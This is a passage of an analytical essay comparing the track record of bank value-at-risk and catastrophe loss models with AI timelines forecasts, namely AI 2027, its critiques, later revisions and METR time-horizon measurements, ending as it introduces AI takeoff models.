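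For rarer events, the wait is impractically long. If a disaster has a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening each year, the chance of n years in a row without one is 0.999^n, which falls to 5 percent when n reaches 2,994. Ruling out an annual risk above 1 in 1,000 with 95 percent confidence therefore takes about 3,000 years without a disaster, or about 4,700 years if one happens in that time. A hundred years without a disaster rule out only an annual risk above about 3 percent.

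Economists have roughly a hundred years of reliable annual growth figures, according to *Possible pitfalls of a 1-in-X approach to financial stability* (2020), an article on Bank Underground, a blog by Bank of England staff. The article also shows how much one observation can change an estimate. The United States had 109 fatal terrorist attacks in the 31 years to August 2001, and an attack at the 95th percentile killed three people. Adding one more month, which included September 11, raised that figure to 13, still a tiny fraction of the deaths that day.

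### Ordinary days and crisis days

These calculations assume that the risk stays the same while the data accumulate. Danielsson (2024) argues in *The One-in-a-Thousand-Day Problem* that it changes in banking. A typical rich country has a systemic crisis once every 43 years, and the acute phase is short, so he estimates that roughly one day in a thousand falls in an acute crisis. Banks try to make a profit on the other 999 days, but in a crisis they try to survive, so they hoard cash, sell assets at a loss and stop lending.

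When the investment firm Archegos could not meet its lenders' demands for cash, Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley acted almost at once and mostly avoided losses. Nomura and Credit Suisse acted more slowly, after long meetings, and lost about $2 billion and $5.5 billion, respectively.

A model fitted to ordinary days therefore describes people whose goals will change in a crisis, and adding more data from ordinary days will not fix that. Each crisis also changes which risks people watch, so the next calm period differs from the last. One senior decision-maker from 2008 told Danielsson, "We used the models until we didn't". The figure of one day in a thousand is rough, but the argument does not depend on it.

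In *It's too risky to rely on financial risk models*, the economist John Kay (2015) drew a similar conclusion from a later shock. Switzerland pegged the franc to the euro from 2011 until January 2015. When the peg ended, Viniar's successor at Goldman described a 20-standard-deviation event. Kay writes that some banks had estimated the franc's risk from its daily movements, and some had even used data from the years of the peg. Those data could not include the end of the peg. Kay thinks most extreme outcomes come from something outside the model, and that Viniar should have said so in 2007.

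### Too few breaches, then too many

*How Accurate are Value-at-Risk Models at Commercial Banks?* (Berkowitz and O’Brien, 2001), the earliest detailed study of banks' own models, examined six large US banks from January 1998 to March 2000. Each bank should have had about five breaches in 500 days, but only one had more than three. Almost all the breaches fell between August and October 1998, after Russia's default, and they were large. At two banks, the average loss in a breach was about twice the limit. Later studies found the same pattern. The European Central Bank economist Simone Manganelli called the models "very inaccurate!" when discussing the paper at a conference in June 2001 (Manganelli, 2001, *Comments on “How Accurate are Value-at-Risk Models at Commercial Banks?”*).

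Canadian banks were even more cautious. *Do banks overstate their Value-at-Risk?* (Perignon, Deng and Wang, 2008) found two breaches in 7,354 trading days at the country's six largest banks, compared with about 74 expected from a correct model.

UBS had 16 breaches in the third quarter of 2007, its first since 1998, according to FX Markets' *VAR exceptions rise in third quarter*. Credit Suisse had seven. UBS reported 29 breaches for all of 2007 and 50 for 2008, or about one trading day in five that year.

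*An Evaluation of Bank VaR Measures for Market Risk During and Before* (O'Brien and Szerszen, 2014) used confidential daily data from five large US banks. Begley and colleagues collected 497 quarterly reports from large American, European and Canadian banks. The table gives the published results, converted to the share of trading days with a breach, which should be 1 percent.

| Study | Period | Share of days with a breach |
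|---|---|---|
| Berkowitz and O’Brien | 1998 to March 2000 | Under 0.5% |
| Perignon and colleagues | Before the crisis | 0.03% |
| O’Brien and Szerszen | Early 2000s to May 2007 | Near 0% at most banks |
| O’Brien and Szerszen | From June 2007 | 2.7–4% at three banks, 5% and 10% at two |
| Begley and colleagues | 2002–2006 | 0.14% |
| Begley and colleagues | 2007–2009 | 2.4% |
| Begley and colleagues | 2010–2013 | 0.24% |

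The models had about the right number of breaches on average, but nearly all of them came at once, so the averages hide the failure. O'Brien and Szerszen found that, over their whole sample, the breach rate at four of the five banks was close enough to 1 percent to pass a statistical test. The reports that Begley and colleagues collected average 0.54 breaches a quarter, against an expected 0.63.

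The absence of breaches at UBS from 1999 to 2006 was also a warning sign. If the bank's limits had been correct and breaches independent from day to day, the chance of eight years without one would have been about one in 500 million. Regulators penalized only an excess of breaches, so a bank with none looked safe. Manganelli listed this one-sided penalty among the reasons the banks were too cautious.

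### Slow data and convenient errors

Three of the five banks O'Brien and Szerszen studied used historical simulation. In this method, the bank calculates what its current positions would have gained or lost on each day of a past period, commonly about three years. It then sets the limit so that 1 percent of those days are worse. With 750 days, the limit lies near the eighth-worst result. In the summer of 2007, the past period the banks were using was mostly calm, and each new bad day pushed the limit up by only one place in the ranking. UBS used five years of data, so its limit adjusted even more slowly.

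O'Brien and Szerszen compared the banks' limits with those from a much simpler model that used only a bank's past daily profits and losses, not its positions. The simpler model's risk estimate rose quickly after a large move. During the crisis this model still had too many breaches, but it had fewer than the banks' own models, and its breaches did not cluster. Berkowitz and O'Brien had found a similar advantage for such a model in 1998. A bank could not simply switch to it, because the model's risk estimate rose too much after a single bad day and did not show which positions were dangerous.

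Errors in the backtests also helped bad models pass. A value-at-risk model covers only changes in the value of positions a bank holds overnight. Frésard and Pérignon (2010) found that most banks compared the model's estimates with profits that included fees, commissions and trading during the day. This extra income was usually positive, so it hid some of the losses.

Begley and colleagues suspected that some banks also understated their risk deliberately. When a bank's equity capital fell by one standard deviation, it had 1.17 more breaches in the following quarter, an increase of over twice the average number. A bank short of capital gains most from reporting a low limit, because this saves capital immediately and leads to a penalty only if regulators later count too many breaches. Weak banks might also have had weak models, so Begley and colleagues compared banks just inside and just outside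 the green zone. Those just outside, which had already incurred much of the cost of a penalty, had almost five times as many breaches in the next quarter. A bank with five breaches is unlikely to have much worse modelers than a bank with four, so this is good evidence that incentives mattered, though it does not show what anyone intended.

### Expected shortfall and stress tests

Value at risk is the loss that a portfolio exceeds only on its worst days, and it doesn't measure how large the losses on those days are. Suppose two portfolios each lose more than $10 million on ten days in 1,000. The first loses $11 million on each of those days, while the second loses $11 million on nine of them and $500 million on the tenth. Both have a value at risk of $10 million. Expected shortfall, the average loss on days when losses exceed value at risk, is $11 million for the first and about $60 million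 for the second.

In 2016 the Basel Committee adopted a standard that bases capital on expected shortfall over the worst 2.5 percent of days. If losses follow a normal curve, this is 2.34 standard deviations, almost the same as the 2.33 for a 99 percent value at risk, so the change matters only when tails are heavy. Heavy tails also make expected shortfall hardest to estimate, because a year has only about six trading days in the worst 2.5 percent and one large loss can dominate their average. If an analyst's data on the second portfolio missed the $500 million day, the estimate would be $11 million.

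When O'Brien and Szerszen tried the measure on their five banks, their estimates were reasonably close to the average loss beyond the limit before the crisis but too low during it. Danielsson objects that a measure based on losses expected one day in 40 still contains almost no information about losses expected one day in 1,000.

Regulators had already brought in interim rules in 2009. IFLR's *PRIMER* explains that the old rules had left out the credit risk of the assets banks traded, so banks held too little capital to cover their subprime losses. One addition was a second value-at-risk figure, calculated from a past year of severe market stress. This corrects for estimates based on calm periods, provided the next crisis resembles one on record.

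US regulators also turned to stress tests, which LTCM had used. In spring 2009 they estimated how the 19 largest bank groups would fare in a deeper recession, and they told ten of them to add about $75 billion of capital in total. A 2010 law required large banks to undergo such tests regularly. The weakness of these tests is that someone has to choose the scenario. Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023 after rising interest rates cut the value of its bonds. It was not yet subject to the Federal Reserve's test, but the test would have helped little, because the severe scenario for 2022 assumed that interest rates would fall.

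### Independent review of models

In April 2011 the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, issued guidance on model risk, the danger of losses from wrong or misused models. Its main principle was "effective challenge", which meant that people who had not built a model, but had the skill and authority to force changes, should examine its assumptions and compare its results with actual outcomes.

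US regulators replaced this guidance on April 17, 2026. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) keeps effective challenge and still calls for reviewers with expertise, independence and standing. It is meant mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and it does not cover generative AI. The law firm Davis Polk (2026) describes it as more principles-based than the old version. The new guidance is explicitly voluntary. Regulators will not criticize a bank solely for ignoring it, though they can still act against unsafe practices. This may matter because, according to Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026), banks had relied heavily on the earlier text.

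Independent review failed in at least one famous case. In January 2012 an investment office at J.P. Morgan adopted a new value-at-risk model, which the bank's reviewers had approved, and its measured risk fell by about half. An internal inquiry later found that a spreadsheet formula divided by the sum of two numbers instead of their average, which made markets look calmer than they were. The office's trades lost about $6.2 billion that year. Nobody has counted the bad models that reviewers stopped, so this case shows only that review can fail.

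Breach counts have been low since the crisis. O’Brien and Szerszeń (2017), in *An evaluation of bank measures for market risk before, during and after*, found that banks' limits were again too conservative after the crisis. In 2022, a bad year for markets, 28 banks in the United States had 55 breaches, two and a half times as many as the year before, according to Risk Quantum's *US banks’ VAR breaches up 2.5x in 2022*. Even that was fewer than the roughly 70 breaches expected for that many banks at a 99 percent limit. Low counts in ordinary markets are weak evidence that the models will work in a crisis, because banks also had low counts before 2007. When markets fell in March 2020, breaches rose sharply, and British and euro-area regulators temporarily eased the capital penalty for them.

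Comparing several models may be more informative than counting breaches. Danielsson, James and colleagues found in *Model risk of risk models* (2017) that different models give similar risk estimates in calm periods but diverge sharply when markets are in distress, which a bank running only one model would not see.

### When everyone uses the same model

Danielsson thinks stricter rules can spread the kind of forced selling that hurt LTCM, because they lead every bank to react to a shock the same way. According to VoxEU's *Why bank risk models failed*, officials dismissed such warnings before 2007 as too extreme to be realistic.

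The daily data only partly support this argument. Berkowitz and O'Brien found no common movement in banks' limits in 1998. O'Brien and Szerszen found that limits rose together in 2007 and 2008, but over several months. They doubted that such slow changes could set off the rush of selling that the theory predicts. Banks may still have sold together for other reasons, such as a shortage of cash.

Shared models can do harm even if nobody sells anything, because every user makes the same mistake. Insurers face this problem with the models that estimate losses from storms and earthquakes. *Blind Faith* (Leonard, 2015) describes research on the problem that the London insurer Amlin commissioned from the Future of Humanity Institute at the University of Oxford. In 2007 the underwriter Richard Trubshaw complained that buyers, sellers and brokers sometimes all relied on one model with an 80 percent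 market share. For a Category 5 hurricane hitting Houston, his firm estimated a loss of $93 billion and the Lloyd's insurance market estimated $96 billion, but the estimate from one of the largest commercial models was $42 billion.

Floods in Thailand in 2011 shut factories that made about a quarter of the world's computer hard drives, and manufacturers in Japan filed insurance claims for the resulting interruption to their own business. The widely used models had left out claims of this kind. Lloyd's alone lost about $2 billion from the floods.

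Anders Sandberg of the Oxford institute also described how users can bias a model over time. They look for mistakes when a result surprises them but accept results they expected. If high estimates surprise them, they correct the overestimates and leave the underestimates in place. Similarly, before the storm Lothar hit Europe in 1999, a German forecasting system automatically discarded the most extreme sensor readings as errors.

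Amlin and the Oxford researchers called for more models built on different assumptions. J.B. Crozet, who ran underwriting models at Amlin, gave the example of a colleague who checked an elaborate terrorism model with a rough calculation of his own. The two estimates were close, and because the methods had little in common, their agreement was stronger evidence than agreement between two models trained on the same data.

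Official approval can limit the variety of models in use. Until a magnitude 9 earthquake struck Japan in March 2011, a company could sell an earthquake model there only if it adopted the government's view that such an earthquake could not happen. Under the 2026 US guidance, banks should consider the assumptions, data and methods that several of their models share, but each bank is responsible only for its own models.

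## The AI 2027 timelines model and its successors

Banks could test their loss models against thousands of trading days and still miss the largest losses. Forecasters of AI timelines have much less data to test against, because the systems they are forecasting don't exist yet. The best-known forecast is *AI 2027*, a month-by-month scenario published in April 2025 by the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo. In the scenario, AI systems take over AI research during 2027 and soon far exceed human ability. Almost a million people visited the website within weeks.

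The story came with five research appendices and simulation code. The timelines appendix, mainly by Eli Lifland and Nikola Jurkovic, estimated when a "superhuman coder" would arrive. They defined this as an AI that does an AI researcher's job 30 times as fast and 30 times as cheaply as a person.

### From task lengths to a date

The forecast started from METR's time horizons. METR pays skilled programmers to do software tasks and records how long they take. For each AI system, it fits a curve relating the chance of success to the human time. The system's time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50 percent. METR's original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), put the horizon of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, one of the strongest models at the time, at about 50 minutes. Horizons at 80 percent success were about one-fifth as long. Horizons had been doubling every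 seven months, and the doubling time may have begun to shorten in 2024.

Lifland and Jurkovic used the 80 percent figure, which they set at 15 minutes. In the simpler of their two methods, each first chose the horizon at which an AI would count as a superhuman coder. Jurkovic chose a month and a half of human work, and Lifland chose ten years because he thought METR's tasks were much tidier than real research. They then projected the horizon forward with a first doubling time of 4.5 months. Each gave about 40 percent probability to exponential growth and about 40 percent to superexponential growth, in which every doubling takes 10 percent less time than the last. They added a few months for the new system to become cheap, and shortened the total to allow for AI speeding up its own development. They ran the calculation many times with different parameters to produce a spread of dates.

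### A curve that reaches infinity in 45 months

In June 2025 a computational physicist who blogs under a pseudonym, titotal, in *A deep critique of AI 2027’s bad timeline models*, went through the code line by line. The most serious objection concerned the superexponential option. The first doubling takes 4.5 months, the second 4.05, the third 3.645, and so on. The first n doublings together take:

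45 × (1 − 0.9^n) months

As n grows, 0.9^n shrinks toward zero, so an unlimited number of doublings fits into 45 months. Solving for the horizon H at t months gives:

H = H₀ × (1 − t/45)^(−6.6)

H₀ is the starting horizon. The formula has the same form as von Foerster's doomsday equation, since both divide by a power of the time left until a fixed date. That date depends only on the first doubling time divided by the reduction, here 4.5 months divided by 0.1, and not on the starting horizon.

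A Reddit user, mambo-12345, ran the simulation with a starting horizon of 15 nanoseconds instead of 15 minutes. That is 60 billion times shorter, and too short for a person to do anything. The median arrival date for the superhuman coder moved only to 2035, and the most likely date was still mid-2026.

The table shows why. It lists how many months each curve takes to reach the two forecasters' thresholds, counting a month of work as 167 hours and leaving out the later adjustments.

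| Start and threshold | Exponential | Superexponential |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes to 1.5 months | 45 | 29 |
| 15 minutes to 10 years | 73 | 37 |
| 15 nanoseconds to 1.5 months | 206 | 44.6 |
| 15 nanoseconds to 10 years | 234 | 44.8 |

As titotal acknowledged, a formula that eventually breaks down can still be a good approximation for a while, and Lifland and Jurkovic stopped using this one once the horizon reached their threshold. But the choice of curve matters well before then. With Lifland's threshold, this curve takes three years off the forecast. Yet the original code made each doubling time 10 percent shorter than the last in every run. At 5 percent the curve would reach infinity after 90 months, and at 20 percent after 22.5 months.

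World3 had a similar weakness, because its builders tested higher limits but still treated them as fixed. Anyone who varied the starting horizon or the threshold in this forecast would also have found it reassuringly stable, but that stability came from the equation. Unlike World3, which had a single structure, Lifland and Jurkovic's model gave this curve an explicit weight of about 40 percent, so a skeptical reader could remove it and see what remained.

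### Other problems in the code

Even without it, the model would not have produced ordinary exponential growth, because every curve included an allowance for AI speeding up research. titotal ran that part of the model backward and found that it implied AI progress was about two-thirds faster in early 2025 than in 2022. Jurkovic himself had estimated the speedup from AI tools at 3 to 30 percent. The two forecasters had set the current speedup at about 10 percent, in line with that estimate, without noticing what their equation implied about earlier years. To match both years, they would have had to assume that even a superhuman coder speeds up research by only 17 percent.

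METR's record contained 11 models. When titotal fitted the superexponential curve and another accelerating curve to it, each with three parameters, both matched the data almost equally well. One reached infinity by 2030, while the other gave a time horizon of a few months at that date. Six curves, each with some argument for it, gave predictions for the arrival of the superhuman coder that ranged from within a year to never.

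Lifland and Jurkovic preferred their second method, "benchmarks and gaps". It first estimated when AI would match the best human score on RE-Bench, a set of research engineering tasks, and then added time for everything the test left out, such as working on large codebases. The write-up presented a curve fitted to RE-Bench scores, but the code instead used a range of dates that each forecaster had chosen by judgment. The curve gave an 80 percent range from early 2026 to early 2027, while Lifland's range ran from September 2025 to January 2031. He told titotal that the curve had "informed" the dates.

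The group had also publicized a graph in which METR's data points closely followed an accelerating curve, but the curve did not come from the timelines model. According to its caption, each doubling got 15 percent easier, rather than the model's 10 percent. The first version of the graph also left out the two earliest AI models, which fit the curve worst.

### What the authors conceded and what they defended

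Lifland checked the critique for factual errors before it appeared, and accepted several of its points. He ran the simulations that reached a superhuman coder in March 2027, as in the story, and agreed that the published graph did not represent them. He promised to correct the account of the RE-Bench step. He also dropped one argument for superexponential growth, that companies now release models sooner after training them. titotal had pointed out that shorter delays would make progress look faster than it was. A revised model let the 10 percent vary and gave estimates about two years later than his previous ones.

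The modelers kept their other arguments. They thought people need few extra skills to go from week-long projects to year-long ones, so this step might be only half as hard as going from an hour to a week. That matches the 10 percent rule, since each step is roughly six doublings and 0.9^6 is 0.53. They also pointed to the faster doublings of 2024 and 2025. More tentatively, they suggested that an AI better than people at tasks of every length should have an infinite horizon, though they noted that METR's definition might never produce one.

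The evidence for these arguments is thin. titotal expected year-long projects to be harder for AIs because they learn from examples, and fewer examples of such projects exist. METR reported that an exponential fitted its data up to March 2025 much better than a hyperbola, a curve that reaches infinity at a fixed date. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalyzed results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks. Tasks that take people 30 minutes were hardly more difficult for the AIs than tasks that take two minutes, but outside that range difficulty rose steadily with length. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours. Leading models had only just passed through the easier range when *AI 2027* appeared, which may explain part of the speedup its authors saw. This evidence doesn't settle whether year-long tasks are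 much harder than week-long ones, because METR had no tasks that long.

The deeper disagreement was about whether to publish such a model at all. The critic titotal wrote that nobody should base life decisions on "shoddy toy models" and that plans should work under extreme uncertainty. In the AXRP interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland said that vague statements are more likely to be true, but that it is still valuable to work out a specific hypothesis in detail, even an unlikely one. Openness also did some good, since the nanosecond test was possible only because the code was public, and the criticism changed the model within months. But most readers encountered the forecast as a gripping story backed by research, and probably few of them saw the corrections.

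The model forecast a superhuman coder in December 2028, but Lifland had published a personal median of 2030 because he suspected the model contained mistakes he had not found.

### A larger model and a smaller one

In December 2025, the group replaced the model with the AI Futures Model, which forecasts when an "Automated Coder" will arrive. This is the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The model tracks effective compute, the computing power used to train an AI multiplied by the efficiency of the software, and uses METR's trend to set how much of it an Automated Coder needs. It then simulates people and AI systems doing research together, with each improvement raising the share of coding that AI can take over. Its dates were about three years later than the old model's, mostly because the group now expected less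 speedup before coding was fully automated. The old model's treatment of this speedup had failed titotal's backward run.

Thomas Kwa, a METR researcher, admired the detail of the AI Futures Model, which has 33 parameters, but thought it made the model fragile. In February 2026 he proposed an alternative in METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032*. In the AI Futures Model, the "doubling difficulty growth factor" sets whether each doubling of the time horizon is easier than the last, and changing it alone could move the predicted arrival of the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049. This parameter made the old 10 percent assumption adjustable, but the forecast still depended mostly on it.

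Kwa's model has eight parameters and doesn't use time horizons. It has two equations:

dS/dt = (L / (1 − f))^α × C^ζ × S^(1 − β)

f = 1 / (1 + (E / (C × S))^v)

S is the efficiency of AI software, C is computing power and L is the number of human researchers. The share of research tasks that AI can do is f, and E is the effective compute at which that share is one half. In the first equation, people work only on the tasks AI cannot do. If f is 0.9, they work on a tenth of the tasks and finish them ten times as fast. The exponents α and ζ set how much labor and computing power contribute, and β sets how quickly further improvements get harder to find. In the second equation, v sets how fast better AI leads to more automation. Kwa assumed that effective compute must grow between 4.5-fold and 67-fold to raise the automated share from 50 to 73 percent.

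The date of 99 percent automation can be estimated by hand for a middling case, in which AI could do 37.5 percent of research tasks in January 2026 and v is near the middle of Kwa's range. Reaching 99 percent then requires a two-million-fold increase in effective compute. At the start, software improves fivefold a year and computing power grows 2.6-fold, so effective compute grows 13-fold a year. At that pace, the increase would take 5.7 years and end in September 2031. In Kwa's simulations, computing power grows more slowly after 2029, and the pace of software progress varies with automation and with the difficulty of further improvement. Their median date for 99 percent automation is 2032.

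Kwa spent about 15 hours on the model and called the inputs "basically educated guesses", drawn from other timelines models and from asking around. He wanted to backtest it but thought this was probably not feasible, because the model mainly describes AI automating research, and very little of that happened before 2025. Every model of AI research automation has this problem, whereas a bank with too few breaches on record can wait for more.

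Even so, he concluded that any reasonable model would predict superhuman AI researchers before 2036 unless progress stalled or someone deliberately slowed it. That is a strong claim to rest on two related models, since he built his from the AI Futures Model and took many of the same inputs. The similar dates show that the extra complexity makes little difference, but they don't show that the shared assumptions are right.

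### Time horizons at the end of 2026

Time horizons have kept growing quickly, and the measurements have become less precise. METR estimated the horizon of Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95 percent interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. In a note on the limits of the method, METR (2026) stressed that those error bars should be taken seriously. The upper bound is 11 times the lower, a gap equal to 14 months of growth if horizons double every four months. For Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, the estimate was about 12 hours, with an interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. METR had few tasks that long, and for many of them it had to guess how long a person would need. In May it added a warning to its results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

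On November 20, METR released a longer set of tasks along with an analysis, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), whose full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that horizons double roughly every 3.6 months.

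These figures allow a rough check on the 2025 curves. If a work week is 40 hours and the 80 percent horizon is still about a fifth of the 50 percent horizon, the 80 percent horizon is now near 8 hours. For nineteen months after April 2025, the exponential curve gives 4.7 hours and the superexponential curve gives 9.2, so the superexponential curve is closer to that estimate so far. But a plain exponential that doubles every 3.6 months gives 9.7 hours, so the data cannot show that doublings are getting shorter. By August 2028, the 2025 exponential curve would give a horizon of about three working weeks, and the superexponential curve would give more than 200 working years.

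The trend is more robust than the individual horizons. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, allowed for errors in the human times and found that doubling times moved by less than 10 percent, while the horizons themselves could shift by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. He could not test whether METR gave its harder tasks to more skilled people, a bias that could change the doubling time as well.

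A time horizon also measures ability at only one kind of work. METR's original tasks were self-contained software problems that a computer could grade. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* estimated that horizons were about 20 times longer on large programming jobs whose results are especially easy to check than on METR's tasks, though its author had expected a factor of four. The models do worse on tasks that require judgment. METR asked them to design new tests of AI ability, and its staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

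The technology writer Ramez Naam argues that horizons measured on benchmarks are a poor guide to performance in real research. OpenAI and Google have published data on how often their models succeed at their own staff's tasks. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares these data with the horizons that METR's trend implies for the same models at 80 percent success. The implied horizons were 33 times longer than OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times longer than Google's. Redwood Research had estimated a gap of only two or three times for ordinary company tasks. The 80 percent threshold may explain some of the difference. If one internal task in ten is impossible for reasons unrelated to its length, a model has to succeed at 89 percent of the others to reach 80 percent overall, which can make its horizon very short. Naam's comparison is still a strong reason for caution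 when using METR's chart to predict when research will be automated.

### The scenario against events

*AI 2027* made dated predictions, so people could check them as events unfolded. An early outside review, *Checking in on AI-2027*, found at the end of September 2025 that the predictions for that summer had come true about a month late. These were the easiest predictions to get right, since the scenario was published only a few months before.

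Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, compared each measurable quantity with the scenario's prediction. In February they estimated that progress was at about 65 percent of the predicted pace, and in July they raised the estimate to about 75 percent. The average combined very different results. The leading AI company's revenue was at about 80 percent of the prediction in February and later overtook it. AI's speedup of software research, which drives the second half of the scenario, was at only 17 percent.

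In August the group graded the scenario again. It thought the chapter for early 2026, titled "Coding Automation", had been very accurate. The story's Chinese developers trail the American leader by six months, and the real gap was about seven months. The chapter for mid-2026, "China Wakes Up", was less accurate, because the Chinese government had not merged the country's AI projects as the story described. Among the measured quantities, the least accurate prediction was for public concern about AI, which had not risen in the survey the group had chosen.

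Saying that events moved at 75 percent of the predicted pace is generous to a forecast that ran late, because it assumes the forecast got the sequence of events right and only their speed wrong. Nothing that happened before mid-2026 could test the sequence predicted for 2027, when the scenario departs from existing trends.

### The record of revisions

The table lists the medians the group has published since *AI 2027*, though the target has changed over that time. An Automated Coder is slightly less demanding than the original superhuman coder. A Superhuman AI Researcher is more demanding than either, because a company would rather rely on it with no human researchers than have the world's best human team without AI.

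| Date | Forecast | Milestone | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | First model | Superhuman coder | December 2028 |
| April 2025 | Lifland | Superhuman coder | 2030 |
| June 2025 | Lifland's revised model | Superhuman coder | 2030 |
| December 2025 | Kokotajlo | Automated Coder | Late 2029 |
| December 2025 | Lifland | Automated Coder | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Kokotajlo | Automated Coder | Mid-2028 |
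| April 2026 | Lifland | Automated Coder | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | Kokotajlo | Superhuman AI Researcher | About the end of 2028 |
| November 2026 | All the forecasters | Superhuman AI Researcher | 2027 |

The 2027 in the title was never the group's median. The story's timeline resembled Kokotajlo's median when the writing began, but by publication none of the authors had a median that early.

AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) explains the April change. New models had stayed on the faster trend in METR's data, so Kokotajlo shortened his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4. He also cut the horizon he required of an Automated Coder from three years to one, because Opus 4.6 had impressed him. On a plain exponential, the first change shortens the remaining wait by 27 percent, or about a year, and the second removes 1.6 doublings, or about six months. Together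 they roughly account for the shift in his median, so about a third of the shift came from a new opinion about what the milestone requires rather than from a new measurement.

By August the AI Futures Project was less confident in time horizons. It acknowledged that nobody knew which horizon corresponds to an Automated Coder, or whether any finite one does. It now preferred to extrapolate uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers. In the simplest version, uplift minus one doubles at a steady rate. Kokotajlo put present uplift at 2, the doubling time at 5 months and the level for an Automated Coder at 20. Uplift minus one must then grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.25 doublings, or 21 months, and gives a date of May 2028. But estimates of present uplift vary widely. Anthropic's staff reported a factor of 4 in a survey, which would bring the date forward to September 2027. Kokotajlo's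 lower bound, from a METR experiment, was 1.04, which would push the date back to the spring of 2030.

A third method extrapolated the revenue of AI companies, and all three methods gave similar dates. Kokotajlo took this as a reason for more confidence. But the same people had chosen the parameters for all three, and they conceded that they might have unintentionally leaned toward their existing views.

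The largest revision followed an investigation by METR, whose staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic from August to October. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR's main measurement, a score combining many benchmarks, had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. METR guessed that AI caused about 80 percent of the current acceleration. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so readers cannot check that guess.

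Five days later, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, reported that they all now expected a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027. They calculated that AI progress was 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be. That put the world five months ahead of the *AI 2027* story on research speedup, which in February had been one of the measures furthest behind it. Others also thought METR's findings suggested that full automation would come sooner. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, called them a strong reason to shorten timelines, and Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, considered them the most important news about AI risk in a couple of years. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the investigation.

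### Learning, or ranges that were too narrow

Forecasters should revise their forecasts when new evidence arrives, and they should not be able to predict the direction of their next revision. The record looks reasonable by that standard, since Lifland's median moved from 2030 to early 2032 during 2025 and was back at mid-2030 by April 2026. A large revision can also stay within the original range. In January 2026, Cotra forecast that the longest time horizon at the end of the year would be 24 hours, with a 60 percent chance that it would fall between 15 and 40. Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours within weeks, and she retracted the forecast in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026). Yet a work week is about 40 hours, which is at the edge of her original range.

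The August forecast did worse. Even the most aggressive version of the AI Futures Model, Kokotajlo's, gave less than a 4 percent chance that AI would be speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7 or more in November. He made that forecast less than three months ahead, and a model should be most reliable over such a short period. The miss could be bad luck, or the 1.7 could be wrong. It was calculated by adding 80 percent of the measured acceleration of 0.9 to 1. METR said it would not be surprised if the true acceleration were nearer 1.3 times the historical rate, which would make AI's contribution a factor of only about 1.24. But the forecasters accepted the higher figure and concluded that their model had been wrong.

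They had also adjusted for model uncertainty only by making early dates less likely. Lifland had moved his August dates later in case the model contained mistakes. Brendan Halstead, a third forecaster, had lowered the model's 70 percent chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030 to 60 percent because he thought it was too confident. The surprise was toward earlier dates, which is good evidence that the ranges were too narrow, though one surprise is not enough to tell by how much.

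The group produced a new forecast by keeping the old model and discarding every simulated run that did not match a speedup of 1.7 in November. The remaining runs had a median of February 2027 for the Superhuman AI Researcher. These runs were extreme outcomes of a model that had just failed, and the group had selected them using a single, very uncertain number. The group also used several simpler extrapolations, which gave dates between July 2027 and the middle of 2028, but these too relied on METR's report or on Anthropic's accounts of its own work.

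The new forecast will be easier to check than most because 2027 is about to begin. It assumes that nobody deliberately slows AI development by much, but the same post calls for such a slowdown. If governments or companies agree to one, the forecast will go untested.

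## Models of AI takeoff

Takeoff models, which estimate what happens once AI can do AI research, all contain the same reinforcing loop, in which better AI does more research and that research produces better AI. In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good wrote that once machines could design better machines, "there would then unquestionably be an intelligence explosion". In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) argue that an explosion does not necessarily follow, because new ideas may get harder to find faster than the machines get better at finding them, or research may stall for lack of chips, data or human judgment.

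### Three versions of the loop

Tom Davidson built an influential early model at the foundation Open Philanthropy. In the model, described in *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds* (2023), AI ability rises continuously with the computing power used for training and with work on algorithms. As ability rises, AI takes over more jobs, including research jobs. According to *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, the main forecast is that AI would take about three years to go from being able to do 20 percent of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to being able to do all of them. Significantly superhuman AI would follow within another year. The research group Epoch AI wrote the code and published *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds*, which lets readers change the parameters.

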